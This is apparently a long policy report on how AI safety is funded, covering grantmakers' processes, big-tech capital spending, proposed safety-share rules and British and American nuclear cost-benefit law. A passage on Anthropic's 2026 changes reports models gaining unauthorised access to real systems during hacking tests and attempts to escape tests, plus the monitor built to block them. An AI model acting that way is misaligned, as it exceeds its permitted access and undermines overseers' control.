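Coefficient Giving has also shortened its investigations. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator, and staff have cut steps that caused delay, especially for grants clearly above its funding threshold. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10m for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage other leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

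Whether approving grants quickly is wise depends on how many mistakes a slower process would catch. Suppose that two more months of investigation would expose one $10m grant in ten as worthless, saving an average of $1m per grant. If good projects lose 5% of their value by starting two months late, the delay would cost about $450,000 per grant, so the longer investigation would be worth it. If it would expose only one grant in thirty, it would save about $330,000 per grant and cost about $480,000, so the funder should approve quickly. The institute and the other large grants of 2026 are too new for anyone to know their failure rate.

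### How the S-Process turns opinions into grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn has backed since 2019, uses a more explicit method, the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"), to decide how much each applicant gets. The description below follows the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), except where another source is cited.

1. An organisation applies, usually by asking for a Speculation Grant. These are quick grants that about 40 people can make from budgets of their own, and receiving one guarantees a place in the main round.
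2. Evaluators, called recommenders, estimate how valuable the first dollar to each applicant would be and how that value declines as the applicant gets more. The result is a curve for each applicant.
3. The evaluators discuss the applications and revise their curves.
4. The donor draws similar curves for the evaluators, to say how much he values letting each of them direct another dollar.
5. An algorithm allocates the money. The evaluators in effect take turns, each giving to the applicant with the highest remaining value on their own curves, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, explains.
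6. The donor makes final adjustments.

In an invented example, an evaluator has $500,000 to divide between two applicants, a research group and a newsletter. The evaluator thinks the first $100,000 for the research group is worth 10 points, and each further $100,000 is worth two points less than the one before. The evaluator values the first $100,000 for the newsletter at 7 points, and each further $100,000 at one point less than the one before.

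| | 1st $100,000 | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research group | **10** | **8** | **6** | 4 |
| Newsletter | **7** | **6** | 5 | 4 |

The algorithm picks the five highest values, shown in bold, so the research group gets $300,000 and the newsletter gets $200,000. The lowest value funded was 6 points, which is the evaluator's funding bar for this round, and nobody had to choose it in advance.

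An applicant can get a grant with the support of only one evaluator. If an evaluator has $100,000 to allocate and values only one applicant, that applicant gets the money, whatever the other evaluators think. In 2025 the fund recommended $1.607m for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, and $1.561m of that came from a single panel of three evaluators. The largest panel, with six evaluators, contributed $46,000. The algorithm may explain part of the gap, because evaluators have less reason to give to an applicant that somebody else has already funded.

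This rule protects unusual ideas that a committee would reject. It also favours applicants whom one evaluator has badly overrated, because the highest of a dozen guesses is likely to be too high. The fund partly corrects for this with a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", a simulated evaluator that allocates money using the average of the real evaluators' curves.

Evaluators can also try to game the process. An evaluator who expects a colleague to fund a popular laboratory could understate its value to save money for a favourite project. Mowshowitz, who has served as an evaluator, concedes that some gaming is possible but thinks it would be obvious to the other evaluators.

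### The 2026 round

In 2026 Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second donor, and the round ended far above its advance estimate. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected its main panel to distribute $10m–20m, and each of the two specialised panels, on freedom and fairness, to distribute much less. Manifund gives the results as they stood in mid-October:

| Source of recommendations | Advance estimate | Recommended |
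|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10m–20m | $13.49m |
| Freedom Track | $2m–4m | $31.22m |
| Fairness Track | $2m–4m | $8.02m |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | – | $10.40m |
| Total | $14m–28m | $63.13m |

The total was three times the midpoint of the estimate. The second donor does not account for all of the difference, because Tallinn's share alone, $34.10m, was above the top of the range. The previous round also exceeded its estimate, totalling $34.33m against a range of $10m–20m. The Freedom Track's evaluators recommended $13.99m in that round, but a year later the fund still estimated $2m–4m for the track.

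Exceeding the estimates can be reasonable, because a donor who funds whatever clears a bar should spend more when applications are better than expected, and a fixed budget would prevent that. But the published estimates were a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to apply, and the track names were not much better. In 2025 the evaluators often funded applications outside their own track's theme, and applications aimed only at freedom received just $1.11m.

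The round had more serious problems after the evaluators finished. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators, delays in grant decisions", according to Manifund. Some applications that evaluators wanted to fund did not go forward. The company had asked a panel of nine outside organisations for opinions on 30 to 35 disputed grants, and later said it had wrongly described the panel as able to approve or veto them. In October the fund withdrew one recommendation because of the recipient's public statements.

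A donor can reasonably refuse to fund someone whose conduct is harmful, but the curves leave out conduct and measure only the value of more money to each applicant. The algorithm made the first part of the decision unusually explicit. People then settled the disputed cases under rules that not all the participants understood.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what the fund's evaluators would have funded if Tallinn had provided more money. Few donors publish such a list, which other donors can use to see where the next dollar would go.

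### What the OpenAI Foundation has yet to disclose

The OpenAI Foundation could become one of the largest funders of AI safety, but it has published less about its choices than Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its "AI resilience" programme covers biological and cyber defences, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. In June it said it was finalising more than $130m of grants under this programme. By 1 November it had not published a list of them, and it had no way for AI safety groups to apply, according to Manifund.

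Figures for the whole foundation are larger, but they are a poor guide to its spending on safety because they include other work, such as research on curing diseases. Manifund cites a report in Inside Philanthropy that the foundation had announced $815m of commitments across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200m.

Without the list, outsiders can't tell whether the grants are additional, how the foundation divides its money between model safety and other kinds of resilience, or whether it funds critics of OpenAI. The foundation has more need than most funders to disclose this information because it has a stake in the company. It had named only three members of its AI resilience team and described the team as "still small", which might explain part of the delay.

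### Results that nobody can observe

GiveWell can check whether fewer children die where it has paid for malaria nets. An AI safety funder can't make a comparable check because nobody can observe a small fall in the chance of a rare disaster. Even if a catastrophe happens, a grant meant to prevent it may still have been a good bet.

Funders therefore point to intermediate results. Coefficient Giving's best example is MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first group had five fellows. It now runs several groups of around 100 people each year, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

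That growth is impressive, but it doesn't show that risk has fallen. MATS accepts 4–7% of applicants, and some of those it selects would have found safety jobs without it. Some alumni work at leading AI companies, where a safety researcher may make a model both less dangerous and easier to sell. The figure comes from MATS, and Berger discloses that his wife works there.

Coefficient Giving also chose the example after it had succeeded. A fairer test would examine the outcome of every speculative grant from 2019. Even if the funder had made 100 such grants at $250,000 each and 99 had achieved nothing, one MATS could well be worth the $25m spent.

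Few people outside the funders and their grantees have evaluated these grants, and the incomplete public record makes doing so difficult. By 1 November, Coefficient Giving's two main funds for AI and catastrophic risk listed about $287m of grants for 2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Manifund found that the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute were missing from Coefficient's database. Entries can appear months late and sometimes move from one fund to another.

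In response to the charge that its estimates are too weak to rank grants, Coefficient Giving says it spreads its money over many approaches that seem useful in a wide range of futures, so it doesn't rely on a single estimate. It also says that many of its best grants were "deeply inframarginal", meaning far above the bar for funding. The hard part of those grants was finding a founder or helping to build an organisation, and a precise estimate would not have changed the decision.

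The second reply is sound when a project really is far above the bar. In the invented table, halving the training programme's estimated benefit would take it from 1.2 to 0.6, below the bar, but a project at 10 would fall to 5 and stay above it. However, the people who judge a grant to be far above the bar often helped to create the organisation it funds. Two teams could score the same proposals without seeing each other's answers. If projects that one team scored far above the bar often looked marginal to the other, the funder would know that the gaps were smaller than they seemed. Funders could also write down what they expect each grantee to achieve in two years and let an outsider check the results. Both exercises would show how far to trust the funder's judgments, though neither would measure the effect on catastrophic risk.

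### When staff time runs out before money

Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on its impact. A funder short of staff should look for grants that do the most good per hour of staff time as well as per dollar.

Suppose a $50m grant takes 200 hours to investigate and lowers the risk of catastrophe by 40 in a million, while a $1m grant takes 50 hours and lowers it by two in a million. The small grant does two and a half times as much good per dollar, but the large one does five times as much per hour of staff time. A funder with plenty of money and few staff should choose the large one. Small applicants may therefore lose out even when their projects are better value. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20m that Coefficient Giving has made date from 2026, which fits this account.

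Other organisations can take over the small grants. In September, Coefficient Giving handed its programme for people moving into AI safety careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation. By November, BlueDot's two main grant programmes had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15m in total, or about $7,200 each. The grant to Resolution was more than 17 times that total.

Funders can also use part-time evaluators, but these evaluators may not have time to investigate every promising application. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had few worthy applicants in 2021 but plenty by 2024. Despite working well beyond the required hours, Mowshowitz had "no way to do a serious investigation of all the potentially exciting applications" and had to rely on rules of thumb. Under such conditions, applicants whom the evaluators already know have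 an advantage, whatever the merits of their projects.

Lightcone Commons, which also uses the S-Process, pays its evaluators 2% of the money that goes through them. It expects to distribute $45m in its first round, so evaluators would receive $900,000 in total. The fee should attract people with other well-paid options, but evaluators may earn less if they advise donors to hold on to their money.

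The most direct remedy is to hire more grantmakers. Coefficient Giving planned to add about 70 staff across the whole organisation in 2026, and in September it said it was hiring aggressively. According to Manifund, its careers page listed no open roles by mid-October, although it still accepted general expressions of interest. The organisation may have been between rounds of recruitment. Hiring is also hard because, according to Berger, some of the people it wants could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company, and regard that work as about equally useful.

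## How AI companies justify capability spending and what share goes to safety

The AI companies that outbid philanthropies for staff have to justify their budgets to shareholders, and they spend most of their money on capability. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fixed fraction of its computing power to safety, and a group of prominent researchers has asked every large AI company to spend a third of its research budget on safety. Both are share rules, which set safety spending as a fraction of capability spending or of a total that includes both.

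### Spending plans for 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta made more than $210bn of capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*. Their plans for the whole year grew by about $85bn between January and October:

| Company | January plan | July plan | October plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
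| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |

Microsoft lowered its plan in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut doesn't suggest weaker demand.

The four companies now spend nearly all the cash they generate on data centres and other fixed assets. In the first nine months of 2026 they spent $496.7bn on these assets, while their operations brought in $498bn, according to a Turkish market report, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, their operating cash exceeded this spending by $144bn. Alphabet and Meta spent more than $66bn buying back their own shares in the first nine months of 2025 and nothing in the same months of 2026.

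### Demand and expected revenue

The simplest reason for building data centres is that customers are paying to use them. Microsoft's cloud business, Azure, had sales of $33.2bn in the third quarter, up 48% in a year, and Google's cloud sales more than doubled (Love and Soper, 2026, *Big tech's $750 billion AI bet faces strain with slowing core growth*, Bloomberg). Amazon's cloud sales grew by 39% to $46bn, according to Finance.ua. Outsiders can check these figures in the companies' accounts, which makes demand the best supported of the reasons. But some of the customers are AI developers that the same cloud companies have invested in, and their demand will last only as long as they can pay.

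A data centre ordered now will mostly serve customers in later years, so a company also has to forecast its revenue. Anthropic's forecast must be very high, because a New York Times tally puts its agreements to buy computing power, chips and data centres at up to $807bn over the coming decade, although some are conditional. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) cites this tally and reports figures from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public. Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3bn, fourteen times as much as a year earlier. Computing and infrastructure cost it $8.95bn, or 55% of revenue, down from 201%.

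Spread evenly, $807bn is about $81bn a year. If computing stayed at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need about $147bn in yearly revenue to support that, four and a half times its rate in the first half of 2026. Its recent growth makes this conceivable. If the forecast is too high, however, Anthropic will have promised to buy computing that it can't sell. The economist Li Gan notes the filing's warning that the company may hold infrastructure poorly suited to its needs (*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, 2026).

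### Loss of position as a threat

Executives also argue that investing too little is riskier than investing too much. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors this in July 2024 and added that Google could find other uses for spare equipment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the core business plan in Anthropic's filing as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this.

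This is a threat-reduction justification, where the harm is losing competitive position. Google's search business shows why executives take that threat seriously. Advertising from search and similar channels brings in about half of Alphabet's revenue, and its growth in the third quarter was the slowest in five quarters. Google has added AI answers to keep users from moving to chatbots. It earns less from a query in its AI Mode than from an ordinary search, but accepting that makes sense if it would otherwise lose those users altogether.

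The argument has the same weakness as the invented testing director's, because it compares the cost of spending with the whole loss instead of the part that the spending would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a business worth $1tn and a 20% chance of losing it to a rival. Spending an extra $50bn on data centres would lower that chance to 17%, and the company could put the equipment to other uses worth $15bn. If it builds too much, it loses at most $35bn, which looks small beside $1tn. But lowering the chance by three percentage points is worth only $30bn, so the total benefit is $45bn and the company should not build. If the chance fell to 16%, the benefit would be $55bn and the company should build. The executives' comparison would favour building in both cases.

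As in an arms race, if every rival builds as much, the gain disappears and each company has a new reason to build more.

Loss of position also differs from the other harms in this report because one company's loss is often another's gain. If Google's users moved to a better chatbot, Alphabet's shareholders would lose, the chatbot's owners would gain, and the users might be better off. So a threat that gives Alphabet's shareholders good reason to spend $50bn may give the public only a weak reason to want the money spent.

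### Investors' objections and the companies' answers

Investors reacted badly to the third-quarter results. Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount in a day, wiping out nearly $500bn of market value, and Meta's had fallen by 10% since its report. Dan Morgan, a portfolio manager quoted by Love and Soper, said investors were asking "how does all this pay off?"

A rough calculation shows why it is hard to tell whether this spending will pay off. Amazon and Microsoft together plan to invest $390bn in 2026. To earn 10% a year on that over a five-year life, they would need about $103bn of extra cash a year after running costs. In the third quarter, their combined cloud sales were about $24bn higher than a year earlier, or $95bn at a yearly rate, before costs. But much of the new equipment isn't running yet, and buildings last far longer than chips. If the average life were eight years, they would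 need only $73bn a year.

Investors also worry about debt, which companies must repay even if the forecasts behind the borrowing are wrong. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218bn of investment-grade bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article also reports that Bank of America thinks capital spending by the largest data-centre companies could reach $1,163bn in 2027, about $163bn more than the cash available for it.

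Some economists doubt that the benefits will be large enough. Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years. He made that estimate before AI agents could do much programming, and Anthropic's revenue suggests that businesses have since found many more uses. But revenue is weak evidence of productivity, since a firm may buy AI just because its competitors have.

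The companies justify this spending mainly by pointing to their cloud sales. Google's cloud unit more than tripled its operating income in a year. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said the company was working to put more ads in AI Mode and was optimistic about it. Gene Munster, an investor, said new kinds of advertising often start with low margins and improve. These are reasonable arguments that AI can make money, but they don't show that spending $740bn is better than spending $500bn.

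David Hsu of the Wharton business school raised a different objection in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, saying that Anthropic was asking investors to pay for a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". The filing warns of existential risks to humanity. A shareholder with a small stake in the company would bear only a small part of the financial loss from a disaster, so ordinary investor pressure is unlikely to produce enough safety spending. Requiring companies to spend a set share on safety is one way to increase it.

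### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

OpenAI promised safety a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow as the company bought more. This was much less than a fifth of all OpenAI's computing, which is how many readers understood the promise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, used 100 in the first year, and doubled its use every year after that (invented figures). It would use 1,500 units over the four years, and the 20 units promised to safety would be about 1.3% of them.

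*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), an article in Fortune, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that its computing power never came close to the promised level and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for more. One of them said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 5% in each of the four years, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three and most of the computing power in the last. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

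Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not comment for the article. But Leike's public complaint supports their account, and the sources agreed on the central point, though they disagreed about when the trouble began.

Five senators then asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would keep its promise (Office of Sen. Schatz, 2024). OpenAI replied that it would give 20% of its computing to safety-related research over several years (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). In a post, Sam Altman described the commitment as covering "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in NDTV, 2024).

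In the original announcement, OpenAI said it expected many teams to contribute, which partly supports Altman. However, it reserved the 20% for aligning superintelligence and described the safety of existing products such as ChatGPT as separate work. By 2024 OpenAI was describing the same percentage as applying to safety in general, which is an easier promise to keep. The four years end in July 2027. Unless OpenAI publishes how much computing it used and for what, nobody outside the company will be able to tell whether it kept either version of the promise.

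### The call for a third

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2023 paper that the journal Science published in 2024, called on large companies and public funders to devote at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. If the rest goes to capability, that is at least 50 cents on safety and ethical use for every dollar on capability. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, wrote the paper with 23 other scientists and scholars.

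"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" called on major tech companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. It argued that many safety problems would not disappear as models grew, and that only an estimated 1–3% of AI publications dealt with safety. This is a good reason to want more than 3%, though publications are a poor measure of spending. The paper gave no calculation for choosing a third instead of a tenth or a half. It described a third as "comparable" to capability funding, so the figure seems to express a judgment of safety's importance.

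Even one per cent of the four technology companies' capital plans would be about $7.3bn, far more than philanthropies give to AI safety.

### What companies disclose

A share rule requires a published share, and the leading developers disclose little that would help anyone calculate one. Anthropic's filing, quoted by Gan, describes its computing as "a single, fungible pool" for research, model development, customers and internal use. Safety work could fall under any of those headings. Gan also reports that, according to one leading developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing costs went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that figure combines safety and capability research.

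Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy instead of a budget. Goals can be better than a spending share, since a company can reach a goal with little money or miss it after spending a lot. But outsiders can't use goals to compare how much different companies give up for safety.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the best-known comparison of AI developers, gives them letter grades for practices such as risk assessment and governance. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, in the July 2025 edition. The grades don't show what share of its budget a company spends on safety.

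### What Anthropic changed in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment had given the models internet access.

Anthropic's largest known shift of staff towards security began before it knew about these incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says its security team started a company-wide effort in early April because Anthropic's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old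 work, and most had done so by early summer.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused hacking tests of unreleased models by outside testers until the testers adopted new precautions. It also built an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test and alerts a person. It paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, and some stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. It later added tests for the specific misbehaviour, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution, because its earlier checks had given no warning of misalignment that severe.

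A share rule would count little of this. If each of the 150 engineers cost $500,000 a year (an assumed figure) and worked on security for three months, the move cost about $19m, or 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year. Delaying products may have cost Anthropic far more, but that cost would not appear as safety spending. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic also delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns, and that delay would not appear as safety spending either.

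### Spending is an input

The same episode shows how safety spending can miss the danger. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), which was responding to Anthropic's own account, the earliest incident happened in April and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic's engineers were working on security at the time, but "what this work missed was evaluations," the company wrote. It began the review that found the incidents only after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The engineers may well have prevented other attacks, but a record of their hours can't show that.

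The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not run its biological-weapons filters on conversations with its contractors for eleven months, although it had paid to develop the filters. An accountant would still count their full cost as safety spending.

A share rule can also reward the wrong decisions. If a company found a way to test its models at half the cost, its safety share would fall, even though its models were just as safe. Its share would rise if it spent $100m on a useless test.

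The rule's main attraction is that safety spending grows automatically with capability spending. This works if danger rises with capability spending, but either can change without the other. Bengio and colleagues reported that AI chips were becoming 1.4 times more cost-effective each year and training methods 2.5 times more efficient. Together, these gains would let a company with a fixed budget do the equivalent of 3.5 times as much training each year. Its models could become far more dangerous while the rule required no extra safety spending. Conversely, a company that doubled its data centres to serve an existing model to more people would owe twice as much for safety, even though the model was no more capable.

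### What counts as safety

Companies have some freedom to choose what they call safety, because much safety work also makes products more useful. In 2023 OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, among its methods for aligning AI. It also helped make ChatGPT pleasant to use. Bengio and colleagues include honesty, robustness and reducing bias in the work that their proposed third of AI R&D budgets would fund, and customers want all of these too.

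Consider an invented developer with a research budget of $10bn:

| Work | Cost | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling future, more capable models | $0.2bn | Yes | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | $0.1bn | Yes | Yes |
| Protecting models from theft | $0.4bn | No | Yes |
| Monitoring models in use | $0.6bn | No | Yes |
| Making answers accurate and obedient | $2.1bn | No | Yes |
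| Other research | $6.6bn | No | No |
| Safety share | | 3% | 34% |

A developer could meet the call for a third to go to safety just by counting work it already does as safety. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. If a developer monitored all its work at that rate and counted the monitoring as safety, a sixth of its total computing would qualify before it did any safety research.

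The narrow definition is flawed too, because it leaves out protection against theft, which matters a great deal if a stolen model could help someone make a weapon. An accountant could in principle count only work that the developer would not have done for commercial reasons, but that requires the kind of baseline the GEF could not establish reliably.

Safety staff are easier to count when they work in a separate team, but separation may make their work less useful. After OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, it moved the remaining researchers into its wider research division. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, considered the case for the change but granted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model may catch problems sooner, but they may also end up spending most of their time on the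 next product. The company's accounts would look much the same in either case.

### Where the extra computing comes from

Gan's paper uses a simple model of a developer to examine what a share rule would do. The developer initially gives 50% of its computing to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. The speed of capability research increases with the square root of the computing it receives.

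Suppose a rule raises safety's share of computing from 5% to 20%. If the extra 15 points come from capability research, that research falls from 50% to 35% of computing and, at any given level of capability and total computing, proceeds at about 84% of its former pace. If they come from the computing that serves customers, capability research continues at its former pace and customers get a third less. Two developers could therefore follow the same rule and have very different effects on how soon dangerous models arrive.

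In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if the developer goes at full speed. Moving computing from customers to safety lowers the chance to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have had during the dangerous period. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. Gan stresses that these numbers follow from assumed risks, not estimates of real ones, so they can't justify a particular share for safety.

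The paper is more useful on timing. Safety knowledge gained early protects against all later danger, so the developer should do relatively more safety work near the start. A promise like OpenAI's allows the opposite, since it might have left most of the computing until the fourth year. Among the rules Gan tested, committing to a constant share before anyone knows how well safety research works has little downside, unless that research also speeds up capability.

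### The case for a commitment between competitors

A share rule is most useful when rival companies adopt it together. Companies spend on capability because they fear falling behind, and the same fear discourages any one of them from moving resources to safety. Anthropic supports pacing AI development across the industry, but Mowshowitz reads its filing as ruling out doing so alone. If all the leading developers moved the same fraction of their computing to safety, none would have to fall behind the others.

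Suppose two developers consider giving 20% of their computing to safety. A developer that does this alone loses $10bn of business to its rival. Each developer's safety work lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt both companies, which is worth $6bn to each of them. With these invented figures, the results for one developer are:

| | Rival gives 20% | Rival gives nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
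| Developer gives 20% | gains $12bn | loses $4bn |
| Developer gives nothing extra | gains $16bn | no change |

Each developer does better by giving nothing extra, whatever the other does, so neither will give more without an agreement. Both would prefer an agreement because each would gain $12bn. The public would also gain.

Rival companies can agree to spend the same percentage on safety even if they disagree about the probability of a catastrophe. A percentage also scales with the size of the company and, unlike a cost-benefit rule, would not require rivals to show each other their estimates of what every safety project achieves.

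A developer that secretly kept its computing for capability would still gain $16bn. Inspectors can measure a company's total computing fairly well, according to research that Gan cites, and cloud providers can tell whether customers are training models or running them. It is much harder to tell whether a training run is for safety or capability.

One way to discourage developers from labelling capability research as safety would be to count only research they publish. They would then have to share any mislabelled results with their rivals, which would remove most of the advantage of cheating. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a minimum share of computing for transparent safety research. Describing a company's defences in detail could help attackers, so the agreement could set a separate minimum for security and let outside auditors inspect that work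 in private.

Companies might also treat the minimum as all they need to spend. A developer that would have spent 25% on safety voluntarily could use a 20% rule as an excuse to cut back. Companies outside the agreement, in China or elsewhere, could also gain ground on those inside it. A small required share might be workable despite that competition, but requiring a third of all research spending would probably work only if nearly every serious developer took part.

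## Weighing each safeguard's cost against the risk it removes: nuclear and industrial safety

A rule that gives safety a fixed share of a company's budget doesn't show which safeguards the company should buy. Nuclear and industrial regulators take one safeguard at a time and compare its extra cost with the risk it would remove:

cost per unit of risk removed = extra cost of the safeguard ÷ reduction in risk

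Weighing a safeguard's extra cost against the risk it removes combines the incremental-cost and threat-reduction justifications. If sprinklers add £200,000 to the cost of a warehouse and prevent an average of 0.1 deaths over their lifetime, they cost £2m per death prevented. A regulator can compare that figure with the value of a statistical life. Nobody has to set a total safety budget in advance, because the total is the combined cost of the worthwhile safeguards.

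Britain and the United States both weigh a safeguard's cost against the risk it removes, but they differ on how far costs may exceed benefits and on who bears the burden of proof.

### What is reasonably practicable

In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal in London considered whether a mine's owner could reasonably have secured an underground road where a partial collapse had killed a miner. The court held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble of removing it, and may refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 applied the duty to do what is reasonably practicable to employers in general.

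A safeguard that costs £1m and brings £400,000 in benefits fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under the British duty, the employer must still buy it unless a cost 2.5 times the benefit is grossly disproportionate. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the duty in most workplaces, has no formula for deciding when a ratio becomes grossly disproportionate, but it allows a higher ratio for a greater risk. *ALARP "at a glance"*, HSE's guide for its own staff, gives two easy cases: spending £1m to spare five people bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people would not.

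HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through a harder case. A chemical plant has 25 years left to run and a one in 100,000 chance each year of an explosion. Using values from 2003, HSE calculates the benefit of eliminating that risk:

| Harm | People | Value of preventing one case | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent injury | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
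| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |
| Total | | | £9,283 |

HSE thinks a ratio above ten is unlikely here, so the company might have to spend up to about £93,000. That limit is very low for an explosion that would kill 20 people because the explosion is so unlikely. If the true chance were one in 1,000 a year, the limit would be £9.3m. HSE therefore expects companies to test how much their answer depends on uncertain inputs. If an input could be wrong by a factor of three, a cost of twice the limit is not a convincing reason to refuse the safeguard.

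HSE's rules on what counts as a cost are stricter than those in most budget arguments. A company may include installation, training, maintenance and lost production, but it must subtract any savings the safeguard brings. It can't count costs that fall on other people. It also can't argue that it is unable to afford the safeguard, because HSE holds rich and poor companies to the same standard.

For an existing plant, HSE starts from the plant as it stands. This avoids much of the trouble that the Global Environment Facility had with baselines, since an inspector can see what equipment is there and doesn't have to guess what the owner would otherwise have built. For a new plant, HSE starts from a design it already knows to be reasonably practicable, such as one that follows existing good practice.

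HSE also sorts risks into three bands in *Reducing risks, protecting people*. It normally regards risks in the top band as unacceptable, regardless of the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The usual ceilings for hazardous industries are a yearly chance of death of one in 1,000 for a worker and one in 10,000 for a member of the public, according to the consultancy Risktec. In the bottom band, where the yearly chance is below about one in a million, inspectors rarely press for further precautions. Most nuclear work falls in the middle band, where a risk is tolerable only if the operator has done everything reasonably practicable to reduce it.

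The bands guide inspectors, but the legal duty applies in all three, according to *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) by the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator. For high risks, ONR starts from a ratio of ten, which it took from evidence to the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station.

### The American backfit rule

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls a change that it imposes on a plant it has already licensed a "backfit". Before ordering one, it applies up to four tests:

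1. Does the plant need the change to comply with existing requirements? If so, the NRC can order it without weighing the cost.
2. Does the public need the change for "adequate protection"? If so, the NRC may not consider the cost in deciding whether to require it.
3. If neither applies, would the change substantially increase safety or security?
4. If it would, does that increase justify the direct and indirect costs?

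A court forced the NRC to separate the second test from the fourth. In 1985 the agency had added a cost test to its rule, with an exception for changes needed to avoid "undue risk". The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, sued. In 1987 a federal appeals court held that the law on adequate protection did not allow the agency to consider economic costs, according to ELR's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC*. The NRC adopted a new version in 1988, and NRC (1998) described the rule in force a decade later as substantially the same.

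The American rule demands less of a plant's owner than the British duty in two ways. First, the NRC has to show that a backfit is justified, while in Britain the operator has to justify leaving a safeguard out. Second, a cheap change that makes a plant only slightly safer fails the third test even if its benefits exceed its cost, but a British operator would have to make it.

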